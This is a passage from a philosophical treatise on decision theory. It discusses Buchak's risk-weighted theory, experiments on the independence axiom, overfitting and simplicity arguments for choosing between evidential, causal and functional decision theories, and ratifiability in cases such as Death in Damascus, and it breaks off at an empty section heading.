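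### Buchak's defence of Allais's preferences

Buchak's risk-weighted theory, set out in *Risk and Rationality*, allows Allais's preferences without appealing to regret. She holds that rational people can differ in their attitudes to risk as well as in their credences and utilities. Her theory adds a function, r, where r(p) is the weight an agent gives to an improvement she has probability p of getting.

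To value a gamble, the agent starts with the utility of its worst outcome. She then adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is her probability of doing at least as well as the better one. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she cares more about the worst outcomes. Suppose the utilities of $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000 are 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

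| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Under expected utility, an agent with these utilities should take Gambles 2 and 4. Buchak's formula gives Allais's choices, 1 and 4.

Buchak also has a representation theorem. Her main axiom is a weaker version of the sure-thing principle that applies only among gambles that rank the states in the same order. Ticket 1 is worse than ticket 50 in Gamble 2 but better in Gamble 3, so the axiom doesn't require the choices in the two pairs to match. Savage and Buchak can therefore both claim support from axioms, and having a representation theorem is no reason to prefer either theory to the other.

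Her theory has the awkward consequence that an agent should sometimes refuse free information. Suppose that before an agent chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, someone offers to tell her, for free, whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, she will prefer the 10/11 chance of $2,500,000, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to the certain $500,000, worth 1. If it isn't, she gets $500,000 whatever she does. Accepting the information is therefore equivalent to taking Gamble 2, worth 0.9901, so by her own standards she does better to refuse it and take Gamble 1, worth 1.

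Buchak accepts that it can be rational to turn down free information. Many people find this at least as strange as giving up Allais's preferences, and Yudkowsky and Soares count it among FDT's merits that its followers never assign negative value to information. So the best objection to Buchak is also a verdict about a case, and defenders of the sure-thing principle who use it rely on the kind of judgment they ask Allais to give up.

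### Whether people side with the axiom

Savage believed he had made a mistake. If most people reacted as he did once they understood the sure-thing principle, that would be some reason to think their first verdict was an error. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in 1974. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices. People who had violated the principle then read Savage's case for it, people who had respected it read Allais's case for violating it, and everyone chose again. Allais's pattern was still the most common afterwards. But the sample was small, and no money was at stake.

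Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payoffs. At first, 60 violated the principle, and after the arguments 61 did. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it, and 33 of the 87 people who read Allais's argument began to violate the principle. At the end, 50 people had Allais's pattern. Violations of the opposite kind, choosing Gamble 2 and Gamble 3, mostly disappeared. Nobody has a good argument for that pattern, so people seem to have corrected violations they could not justify. Both Savage's argument and Allais's clearly have some force.

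In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used a different method, basing their argument on participants' own choices. Their laboratory experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University.

1. The participants saw 18 rules for choosing between lotteries, illustrated with coloured circles. Six were standard axioms, including transitivity and independence. Six were their opposites, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A", and six were meaningless. For each rule, the participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves.
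2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone.

Any of these decisions could determine what participants were paid. About 85% accepted the typical axiom and about 10% accepted its opposite, so they weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw. But accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to obey it. Among those who accepted independence, 75% violated it at least once.

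Across all six axioms, participants changed their lottery choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards, though they warn against generalising. The results for independence are much less favourable to Savage. The remaining conflicts in each row below ended in some other revision.

| Rule in conflict with the choices | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
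|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives, laboratory | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity, laboratory | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a separate axiom, which requires someone who picks p from p, q and r to pick p from p and q as well. The online figures come from a further experiment, in which 500 people treated independence and its opposite almost identically. If people are as willing to revise their choices to fit a bad rule as a good one, their revisions are poor evidence that the good rule is correct. Online participants with above-average scores on a test of careful thinking dropped the independence axiom about as often as they changed their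 choices to fit it, 30% against 27%. Those with lower scores were twice as likely to follow the axiom as to drop it. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this analysis only suggestive, but its results don't fit the idea that reflective people side with Savage.

Later work has narrowed the result. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time. They found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not for the other axioms. Their own experiment with 451 people tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives and confirmed the pattern, with smaller effects. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports a modified version of the design with four axioms, one of them related to the sure-thing principle. About a quarter of participants violated an axiom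 in a way that could be clearly interpreted, and nearly 70% of those violations were intentional.

The claim that anyone who understood independence would give up Allais's preferences is a prediction about people, and so far the evidence is against it. But these experiments do not show that independence is false. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to see violations of complicated axioms even when someone points them out, and axioms about mixtures of lotteries are hard to follow. Most people also have no training in decision theory.

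### When an axiom deserves more trust than a verdict

A theorem can show that an axiom and a verdict are incompatible, but not which of them to drop. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in the sure-thing principle and 0.8 in the claim that Allais's preferences are rational. Since the two claims are incompatible, her credences in them must not add up to more than 1. She has to lower at least one, and logic alone permits lowering either. A theory that needs several axioms is in a weaker position still, since it is only as credible as their conjunction. If six axioms are independent and each has a credence of 0.9, their conjunction has a credence of about 0.53.

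An axiom deserves more trust than a verdict when we have reasons for it that do not come from cases of the disputed kind. Transitivity is an example. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay $1 for each swap to something she prefers. If she starts with A, she will pay to swap it for C, then C for B, and B for A. She ends up with A again and is $3 poorer. She might see this coming and refuse to trade, so the argument isn't conclusive. Still, it gives us a reason to distrust her preferences that is separate from our reactions to them. People in the experiments also mostly corrected violations of transitivity when they saw them.

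The case for the axiom is also stronger if we can explain why the verdict would seem right even if it were wrong. Someone might prefer Gamble 1 only because the word "certain" attracts her, and change her mind when she sees the prizes arranged by ticket. She should then trust the axiom. Savage thought he was in this position. Another person may understand the same table and still value a guaranteed minimum. The axiom gives her no further reason to change her mind, since she rejects exactly what it adds to her other judgments.

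If we believe an axiom because it fits familiar examples, and the disputed case is unlike them, the axiom is only another intuition stated generally. Savage motivated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win. He should buy it without waiting for the result. This is convincing, but a guaranteed minimum plays no part in the example. Buchak's weaker axiom is enough to explain why he should buy, so the example does not count against her.

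Verdicts about cases have already forced decision theorists to restrict this principle. The student who thinks that studying is wasted effort seems to reason just like the businessman, but nobody concludes that the student shouldn't study. If axioms always took priority over such verdicts, philosophers would have had no reason to require that the states be independent of the choice.

MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs should get the same treatment as Savage's principle. It is a general claim, and FDT conflicts with it in Bomb, but neither fact gives it special authority over people who think the hitchhiker should pay the driver. Most of its support comes from ordinary choices in which nobody has predicted what the agent will do. Its defenders can say that a past prediction makes no difference to someone who already knows what she will get from each option. FDT's supporters deny this, and none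 of the representation theorems contains an axiom that would settle the disagreement.

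## Whether simplicity can outweigh a verdict about a case

Simplicity must support a theory in a different way from axioms, because someone can prefer a complicated theory to a simple one without contradicting herself. Defenders of simplicity treat it as evidence. They argue that if a simple theory agrees with nearly all our verdicts, the few verdicts that conflict with it are probably mistakes.

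### What is simple about each theory

EDT has the fewest ingredients, since it needs only the agent's credences and utilities. The agent already uses conditional probabilities when she learns from evidence, so she doesn't need to learn a new kind of supposition.

CDT needs a notion that EDT does not, either causation or what would happen if the agent chose differently. But it preserves dominance reasoning whenever the choice cannot affect which state is actual. EDT guarantees dominance reasoning only when the choice also provides no evidence about the state, which excludes Newcomb's problem.

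Yudkowsky and Soares point out that someone who used EDT on some days and CDT on others could do better than followers of either theory, but she would need a way to decide when to switch. They offer FDT as "one simple and coherent decision rule" that makes switching unnecessary and needs no ad hoc adjustments for new problems. It also needs no binding commitments or *ratification*, a condition that Jeffrey once added to EDT. Ratification requires an agent to choose only an option that would still look best once she was sure she would choose it.

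The rule is short, but it needs a graph for each problem, and FDT's defenders could adjust the graphs instead of the rule.

### Dividing up the possibilities

Another merit people associate with EDT is *partition invariance*. A partition is a way of dividing the possibilities into states, exactly one of which is actual. A theory is partition-invariant if its verdicts are the same whichever partition we use.

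Savage's formula uses unconditional credences in states. It fails this test because, in Newcomb's problem, it ranks taking two boxes higher under one partition of the states and taking one box higher under another. The table gives the expected payoffs for an agent who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, so her credence that box B is full is 0.5.

| | States: box B is full or empty | States: the prediction is right or wrong |
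|---|---|---|
| One box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Two boxes | $501,000 | $11,000 |

Her credences and the prizes are the same in both columns.

Jeffrey's formula avoids this by using probabilities conditional on the option. Given that she takes one box, the box is full exactly when the prediction is right, so both states have probability 0.99 and both partitions give $990,000. Given that she takes two, the box is empty exactly when the prediction is right, and both partitions give $11,000.

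An option's value is the same whichever partition of states we use to calculate it. Suppose we split a state S into S1 and S2. The value of option A in S is the average of its values in S1 and S2, weighted by the probability of each given A and S. Multiplying those weights by the probability of S given A gives the probabilities of S1 and S2 given A, which are the weights the finer partition uses. So splitting a state never changes the total. Any two partitions have a common refinement, which we get by splitting the states of one according to the other, so both give the same total.

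Causal decision theorists have two ways to deal with the problem. Lewis allowed only partitions into dependency hypotheses. "The prediction is right" is not one of these, because if box B is full, the agent makes the prediction right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. Joyce used imaging, which works with any partition. When the agent supposes that she takes an option, her credence in each of the four kinds of world below moves to the kind where the prediction is the same and she takes that option.

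| World | Credence | Supposing one box | Supposing two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, B full | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One box, B empty | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two boxes, B full | 0.005 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, B empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0.5 |

One box is now worth $500,000 and two boxes $501,000, whether we divide the worlds by the contents of the box or by the accuracy of the prediction. She is 99% sure that the predictor is right, but she gives this a probability of only 0.5 on the supposition that she takes one box, and the same on the supposition that she takes two. Under each supposition, half the probability comes from worlds in which she chose the other option. The prediction is usually correct in those worlds, and changing her choice makes a correct prediction wrong.

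Partition invariance does not favour EDT over Joyce's version of CDT, because the argument about splitting states works for any theory that gives the agent one coherent set of probabilities for each option. It also works for FDT's formula, once the graph is specified. EDT's remaining advantage is that it achieves partition invariance without a causal notion. How much simpler this makes EDT depends on whether we could do without causation elsewhere. If we already need causation to explain what it is for someone to pick up a box, CDT can use it with little added complexity.

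Failing to be invariant is still a serious fault, and it can outweigh agreement with many verdicts. Weatherson's *What Good are Counterexamples?* (2003) illustrates this with *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised to describe how people actually choose. In this theory, people evaluate results as gains or losses from a neutral point, and they tend to avoid risks with gains and take risks with losses. Suppose someone has been given $1,000 and can either take another $500 for certain or toss a coin for another $1,000. Most people take the $500. Now suppose she has been given $2,000 and must either return $500 or toss a coin to decide whether she returns $1,000. Most people toss the coin. Yet in both cases the choice is between a final total of $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

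Weatherson considers prospect theory read as an account of *good* decisions, which its inventors did not intend. Read this way, it would agree with our verdicts about more cases than expected utility theory does. He thinks it would still be unacceptable, because the best choice would depend on how the options were described. This seems right, but the example is unusually favourable to theory. Once we notice that two differently described choices are the same, our verdicts about them conflict, and we have to give one up whatever theory we hold.

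### The overfitting argument

Scientists have a general reason to distrust theories that fit their data perfectly. Suppose that a quantity y always equals x, and that we measure it at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but misread the instrument only at x = 3 and record 4. A fourth-degree polynomial, with five adjustable numbers, passes exactly through all five points, but predicts that y will be −5 at x = 5 and −34 at x = 6. The best-fitting straight line, y = 1.1x, misses four of the five points but predicts 5.5 and 6.6, which are close to the true values. Its biggest miss is at x = 3, the misread point.

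Statisticians call the polynomial's fault *overfitting*. A theory flexible enough to fit every data point also fits the errors in the data, so its predictions are bad. A less flexible theory fits less well, but the points it misses can show which data to check.

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, argues that philosophers, whose data are verdicts about cases, overfit too. (He is not the Williamson who wrote about impossible worlds with Sandgren.) Even if each verdict is probably correct, a set of dozens almost certainly contains some errors. A philosopher who adds a clause to her theory whenever a verdict conflicts with it will eventually add one to accommodate a mistake.

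Williamson's main example is the analysis of knowledge. Philosophers once widely took knowledge to be justified true belief. Then in 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck, as when a man reads the correct time from a clock that happened to stop exactly twelve hours ago. Hardly anyone thinks that this man knows what time it is. Philosophers kept adding conditions to the analysis, and critics kept finding new counterexamples. Williamson compares the added conditions to the extra circles that astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition added whenever a planet was not where their model predicted. Decision theorists have made similar amendments, such as Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which adds a standard of comparison for each state.

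Weatherson had used the same example to argue that we might keep the original analysis and give up the verdict. He proposes four tests for a philosophical theory:

1. It should conflict with few verdicts, and preferably with weak ones or ones about bizarre cases.
2. It should not have unacceptable general consequences, such as making the best choice depend on how we tell the story.
3. It should explain its subject in terms that matter for other purposes.
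4. It should be simple.

On these tests, a theory that fails in one striking case could still be the best available. Weatherson observes that moral philosophers already reason this way, since they count counterexamples to utilitarianism against the theory but rarely treat them as decisive.

Giving less weight to verdicts about bizarre cases would help FDT's defenders with Bomb, where the predictor errs once in 10^24 cases. But it would also weaken most of the evidence for FDT, because near-perfect predictors are bizarre too, and FDT agrees with CDT and EDT about ordinary choices.

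Williamson does not accept Weatherson's example. He says that to dismiss the verdict about the clock, we would have to identify the *heuristic* (an imperfect mental shortcut) that misleads us, find independent evidence that people use it, show how it produces this verdict, and explain why "know" nevertheless refers to justified true belief. He knows of no promising attempt to do this.

The first three requirements seem reasonable for decision theory as well. FDT's defenders might suggest that people rely on the shortcut "treat whatever you can see as settled". This would explain why most of us take both transparent boxes when we see that they are full, and why we refuse to take the box with the bomb in it. People plausibly do use this shortcut, because it works whenever nobody has predicted what they will do. But MacAskill could accept all this and say that the shortcut is correct. Explaining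 where a verdict comes from shows that it is mistaken only if we have some other reason to think the shortcut fails in that case.

Theories of rational choice are closer to ethics than to the study of knowledge, since they concern what people should do. Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that moral philosophers also build models and are therefore liable to overfit. If so, there is no obvious reason decision theorists would be exempt.

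### Flexibility and mathematical ignorance

Flexibility has a drawback even when none of the data are wrong. The philosopher Daniel Greco gives an example in *Biting Bullets*. Suppose an agent knows that someone has rolled a fair die, and then learns that the result is a prime number. In the standard model, six possibilities shrink to three (2, 3 and 5), each with a probability of 1/3, and we can immediately work out which bets she should accept. The model does not allow for someone who isn't sure whether 4 is prime. To include her, we could double the number of possibilities, so that each number is prime in one and not prime in the other. But then learning that the result is prime no longer gives her any information about whether it is 4, and we have to specify by hand how her credences change.

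Greco concludes that it may be better to use the model that ignores logical mistakes, because it explains something. He doesn't discuss FDT, but his point applies to it. An FDT agent also has to consider what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true, and someone has to add the arrows for this by hand. CDT and EDT don't need this extra flexibility.

### Twenty verdicts

An invented example shows how much a simple theory has to make up for when it conflicts with some verdicts. Suppose we have verdicts about 20 decision problems, each with two options, one of which is rational. A complicated theory agrees with all 20 verdicts, and a simple theory agrees with 17. Both theories were fully formulated before anyone collected the verdicts.

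Suppose first that each verdict has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others. If the complicated theory is true, the chance of getting exactly these verdicts is 0.9^20. If the simple theory is true, it is 0.9^17 × 0.1^3, because three of the verdicts must be errors. The verdicts therefore favour the complicated theory by a factor of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, or about 9.5 *bits*, where one bit is a factor of 2. We should prefer the simple theory only if, before looking at the verdicts, we thought it more than 729 times as likely as the complicated one.

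If the verdicts are only 70% reliable, each conflict lowers a theory's odds by a factor of 0.7/0.3, and the combined factor falls to about 13, or 3.7 bits. At 50% the verdicts would be no better than coin tosses and would favour neither theory.

Rejecting a theory at its first counterexample also works badly in the 90% case. The chance that all 20 verdicts are correct is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so this method would reject the true theory about 88% of the time. Williamson calls such methods *error-fragile*, a term from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, because one mistake can do lasting damage. Weinberg (2016) makes the related point in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences* that whether verdicts are good enough as evidence depends on what we infer from them.

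The factor of 729 assumes that the complicated theory was fixed in advance. If a philosopher instead reads the 20 verdicts and then writes a theory to match, and she could have matched any verdicts at all, we had no reason to expect these ones from her theory, and their probability on it is only 1/2^20. The simple theory then does better by a factor of about 175, although it conflicts with three verdicts and hers conflicts with none. If the verdicts are only 70% reliable, the factor is still about 66.

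FDT falls between these extremes. Its defenders cannot draw arrows however they like, since the example of the two calculators settles many cases and most ordinary choices need no special arrows. Suppose they were free to draw or omit the arrow in only three of the 20 problems, and a rival theory disagrees with our verdicts in exactly those three. If verdicts are 90% reliable, the probability of each contested verdict is 0.5 on FDT and 0.1 on the rival. Together, the three verdicts therefore favor FDT over the rival by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. They would favor a theory that implied the same verdicts without this freedom by a factor of 729. The flexibility makes the verdicts weaker evidence for FDT, but they still count against the rival.

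### Errors that verdicts share

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that each verdict is right or wrong independently of the others. This is unlikely on Williamson's own account, since he thinks that people make the same mistakes about cases because they share the same heuristics. He also cites evidence that philosophers' verdicts mostly match those of ordinary people. That agreement shows that a verdict isn't just one person's quirk, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that everybody makes.

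Suppose the three verdicts that conflict with the simple theory all come from one heuristic, so that they are right or wrong together. The three conflicts then count as one, and the factor by which the verdicts favour the complicated theory falls from 729 to 9. Even a small chance of a shared source lowers this factor a lot, because it makes it much more likely that all three verdicts are wrong. The table shows the factor.

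| Chance that the three verdicts share one source | Verdicts 90% reliable | Verdicts 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 729 (9.5 bits) | 13 (3.7 bits) |
| 10% | 68 (6.1 bits) | 7 (2.8 bits) |
| 50% | 16 (4.0 bits) | 3.2 (1.7 bits) |
| 100% | 9 (3.2 bits) | 2.3 (1.2 bits) |

Many of the counterexamples in decision theory seem to share a source. Anyone who thinks that the agent should take both transparent boxes, take Right in Bomb and keep her leg in Bentham's Bulldog's case is probably relying each time on the thought that she shouldn't give up something she already has for the sake of a prediction about her. If so, the three cases together are not much stronger evidence against FDT than one of them alone. The same is true of the many medical variants of the Smoking Lesion that philosophers have used against EDT.

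But shared errors also weaken the case for simplicity. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, distinguishes noise, which scatters data at random, from bias, which shifts them in a consistent direction. Scientists are right to prefer simple models when their data are noisy, because complex models tend to fit the noise. But he argues that when our intuitions are unreliable, the cause is usually bias, which preferring simple theories does not reduce. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, for example, a straight line through its readings will be two degrees too high everywhere, and the fit will not reveal the error, because the readings fit the line as well as correct ones would.

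McIntyre's objection is strong against Williamson, who compares a misleading heuristic to a hidden source of systematic error in an experiment. Williamson can partly answer it. If a heuristic misleads us in only a few unusual cases, a simple theory that fits the rest will conflict with our verdicts in those cases, and we will know where to look, just as the straight line revealed the mistake at x = 3. This works only if most of our verdicts are sound. If people make the same mistake about every problem that contains a predictor, a theory that embodies the mistake could be simple and fit all of those verdicts.

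### What counts as simple

Williamson and Weatherson disagree about which verdicts to give up partly because they disagree about which theories are simple. "Justified true belief" is only three words long, but Williamson thinks the analysis shows signs of overfitting because it combines unrelated conditions. Suppose a man has good evidence for the false claim that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. If Brown happens to be in Barcelona, the man has a justified true belief. Williamson shows that in simple formal models, a person "knows" on this analysis exactly the claims of the form "this or that" where one part is true and the person justifiably believes the other, and these claims hardly form a natural category.

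Counting adjustable parameters is no safer as a measure of simplicity. A wave has only three (height, frequency and starting point), one fewer than a cubic equation, but with a high enough frequency it will pass close to almost any set of points. Mathematicians can even encode several numbers as one, so a model with any number of parameters can be rewritten with one. Williamson therefore treats the count as a useful rule of thumb for scientists and does not expect that we can count the parameters of most philosophical theories.

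The difficulty also arises for decision theories. In everyday English, "do what would be best" is shorter than "do what would be the best news", so CDT seems simpler than EDT. If we start with credences and have to define "would", EDT seems simpler. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov made simplicity exact by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. That length still depends on the programming language, but changing languages adds at most the length of a program that translates one into the other. This addition hardly matters for a very large body of data. But 9.5 bits is little more than one typed character, and no useful translator is that short, so when theories differ by so little, the choice of language can change which one is simpler.

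Another problem is deciding which parts of a theory are adjustable. Williamson and the philosopher Kit Fine disagree about this in an exchange over theories of meaning, in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*. Fine's theory relies on a relation of exclusion between states of the world, which he suggests should count as a constant, like the speed of light, because it does not vary with the meanings of particular sentences. Williamson replies that something can be fixed and still unknown. As long as nobody knows its value, a theory's supporters can adopt whichever value suits them. The same is true of subjunctive dependence. FDT's defenders may say that they have nothing to adjust, because there is a fact about whether the father's choice in Schwarz's example depends on the son's function. But until they can find out what that fact is, they have as much freedom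 as if there were none. Causal decision theorists have less of this freedom, since we can usually find out by experiment what causes what.

Greco mentions an objection from machine learning, where models with enormous numbers of parameters often predict very well. Williamson replies, as Greco reports it, that philosophers mostly want understanding, which we can't get from a model with trillions of parameters. This reply is only partly satisfying, because we also want a decision theory to give the right answer in new cases. The success of these models fits better with Williamson's other point, that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how simply a model behaves.

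### Whether rational choice has to be simple

Even if we could measure simplicity, we would need a reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, discusses four reasons for preferring simple theories in science and argues that none of them extends naturally to the philosophical disputes over whether minds are physical and whether there are abstract objects. He considers theories that posit fewer kinds of things, whereas decision theories differ mainly in their rules, but we can still ask whether the four reasons apply to decision theories.

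- *Success.* Scientists use simplicity and have been very successful, so simplicity is probably a sign of truth. Decision theorists have no similar record, because nobody can check afterwards which option was rational. Huemer also worries that the argument is circular if we use simplicity to establish that science has succeeded.
- *A lower bound.* Theories can be more and more complex without limit, but there is always a simplest. Probabilities must add up to 1, so they have to shrink towards zero as complexity increases. For example, the successive levels of complexity might have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This applies to theories of any kind. But it restricts only the long run, and it allows the second or third level to be more probable than the first. EDT, CDT and FDT are all near the simple end.
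- *Numbers.* There are more complex theories than simple ones. If each level of complexity is equally likely to contain the truth, each complex theory has a smaller share of the probability. This seems to apply to decision theories as well, because it depends only on counting.
- *Risk.* A simple theory is usually compatible with fewer possible observations, so it gains more when one of them turns out to be true. A straight line would be refuted by most sets of three points, whereas for any three points there is a parabola that comes as close to them as we like. So if three points do lie on a line, they support the linear theory more.

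Huemer finds the last of these the most promising. Bradley (2017), in *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*, argues against him that this one applies in philosophy as much as in science. If minds are physical, every physical event that has a cause has a physical one. If minds are something extra, this might or might not be true. Evidence that it is true therefore supports the physical view, which would have been refuted if it were false. Bradley accepts that such arguments are often harder to apply in philosophy, and that philosophers have to work them out one dispute at a time.

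His approach can be applied to EDT and CDT. In Ahmed's bet on the past, EDT implies that the agent should take bet A. CDT implies this on Dorr's account of counterfactuals and the opposite on Lewis's. Suppose someone thinks that A is clearly right, takes this verdict to be 90% reliable, and finds the two accounts equally credible. Her verdict has a probability of 0.9 if EDT is true but only 0.5 if CDT is true, because CDT's implication depends on the account of counterfactuals. The verdict therefore favours EDT by a factor of 1.8. In the Smoking Lesion, for an agent who does not know her own tastes, EDT implies that she should refrain, and every version of CDT implies that she should smoke. If the same person thinks that the agent should smoke and takes this verdict to be equally reliable, it favours CDT by a factor of 9. Together, the two verdicts favour CDT by a factor of 5.

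This argument needs no separate preference for simplicity, because the verdicts themselves give more support to a more exact theory. It also treats the verdicts as evidence about what is rational, as Bradley treats observations as evidence about the mind. Someone who thinks that rationality is a set of unrelated requirements could accept the arithmetic and reply that a simple theory was improbable to begin with. Huemer's and Bradley's arguments do not rule out this reply. EDT's defenders could answer that the requirements must have something in common, or we would not call them all requirements of rationality, but that is a claim about rationality and not about simplicity in general.

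### How much fit to give up

Weatherson says the best theory is the one that does best on balance in his four tests, but he does not say how much each test counts. Statisticians have definite rules for a similar trade-off between simplicity and fit. Under the Akaike Information Criterion, a parameter is worth adding if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Under the Bayesian Information Criterion, the factor must be at least the square root of the number of data points, which is about 4.5 for 20 verdicts. Both rules were made for numerical parameters, not philosophical theories.

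Suppose we patch the simple theory with three exceptions, one for each verdict it gets wrong, and count each exception as a parameter. To be preferred under the Akaike rule, the patched theory must make the verdicts about 20 times as probable as the simple theory does. Under the Bayesian rule, with 20 cases, it must make them about 89 times as probable. We could also count the possible patches. There are 1,140 ways to choose three exceptions from 20 cases. If the patched theories are equally probable at the start, and together are as probable as the simple theory, each starts out 1,140 times less probable than the simple theory.

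| Improvement in fit from the patch | Akaike rule (needs 20) | Bayesian rule (needs 89) | Counting patches (needs 1,140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 729 (90% reliable, independent) | patch | patch | keep the simple theory |
| 68 (90% reliable, 10% chance of a shared source) | patch | keep the simple theory | keep the simple theory |
| 13 (70% reliable, independent) | keep the simple theory | keep the simple theory | keep the simple theory |
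| 9 (90% reliable, one shared source) | keep the simple theory | keep the simple theory | keep the simple theory |

When the verdicts are weak or clearly share a source, the rules all support keeping the simple theory despite its counterexamples. When the verdicts are fairly reliable and mostly independent, the result depends on which rule we choose, and decision theorists have no agreed way of choosing one.

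Verdicts about cases don't have an agreed figure for reliability either. Weatherson recalls Robert Cummins's comparison with Galileo's telescope. People could test the telescope by pointing it at distant mountains and then walking up to them, but we have no such test for verdicts about predictors. For Newcomb's problem, we can at least say that the figure is low. Philosophers remain divided over it, so if it has one right answer, many of the people who have thought hardest about it are wrong. Someone who gave either verdict a reliability of 90% would have to explain why her own reaction is so much more reliable than theirs.

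A patch also adds less complexity if its exceptions have something in common. Three exceptions scattered at random among 20 cases are one choice out of 1,140. If the three are exactly the cases in which someone has predicted what the agent will do, and there are perhaps ten features as natural as this one, the patch is one choice out of ten. An improvement of 13 would then justify it. But verdicts about cases that share a feature are also more likely to come from the same heuristic. If they do, the improvement falls to 9 for verdicts that are 90% reliable and to 2.3 for those that are 70% reliable, and neither is enough to justify the patch.

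## What it costs to revise causal decision theory to fit the cases

Several philosophers have tried to revise causal decision theory to handle choices in which settling on an option makes that option look worse. Their revisions are general rules rather than lists of exceptions, but each gives up a formal property that most decision theorists want a theory to have.

### Two unstable choices

In Death in Damascus, a case that Gibbard and Harper made famous, Death has promised to meet a traveller tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death is a perfect predictor, but he chose a city yesterday and has to keep to it, so she will survive if she is in the other one. In Levinstein and Soares's version, she values her life at $1,000.

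| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Let s be her credence that she will stay. Because Death is never wrong, s is also her credence that he is in Damascus. On CDT, staying is worth (1 − s) × $1,000 and fleeing is worth s × $1,000 − $1, so if she is confident that she will do one, she should do the other. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. If she is 90% sure that she will flee, staying is worth $900 and fleeing $99.

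This is odd but does little harm, since she dies either way. On EDT and FDT, she should stay and save the dollar. Andy Egan (2007) described cases in which one option seems much worse than the other. In his Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, though not if she has to die for it, and she is almost certain that only a psychopath would press the button. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, gives the case these utilities:

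| | She is a psychopath | She is not |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Do not press | 0 | 0 |

On EDT, pressing is worth −90 and not pressing is worth 0. Let q be her credence that she will press, and suppose it is also her credence that she is a psychopath. On CDT, pressing is then worth 10 − 100q, so she should press if q is below 0.1. An agent who is sure she would never press the button should therefore, on CDT, press it. Egan and Wedgwood think she should not press it, whatever she expects to do.

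Even someone without strong feelings about the button might dislike that CDT's recommendation depends on q. Joyce has argued that an agent's expectations about her own choice should not decide what she ought to do, because she can make them false by choosing differently. Some philosophers go further and deny that anyone can have credences about her own acts while deciding between them. If they are right, q is undefined and CDT makes no recommendation.

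### Requiring a choice to be ratifiable

An option is *ratifiable* if, supposing that the agent has chosen it, no other option has a higher expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $1,000 better than taking one, whichever option she supposes she has chosen, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey hoped that this condition would let evidentialists recommend two boxes without using causal notions.

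In the Psychopath Button, neither option is ratifiable. If the agent supposes she presses, pressing is worth −90 and she would do better not to. If she supposes she doesn't, pressing is worth 10 and she would do better to press. So if rational choices must be ratifiable, she has no rational choice. Wedgwood accepts that there may be real dilemmas like this, perhaps including Death in Damascus, but he thinks the Psychopath Button is not one.

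We could say instead that when nothing is ratifiable, every option is permissible. Podgorski rejects this idea in *Tournament Decision Theory*, using a variant of Death in Damascus. The agent's friends and family live in Aleppo, so dying there is worth 100 to her and dying in Damascus is worth 0. Surviving adds 1,000 in either city. Surely she should stay in Aleppo. But neither city is ratifiable, so the strict rule forbids both and the relaxed rule allows both. The relaxed rule keeps the guarantee, which the strict rule gives up, that there is always something rational to do, but it doesn't distinguish between options in the cases that prompted the revision.

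### Deliberating to an equilibrium

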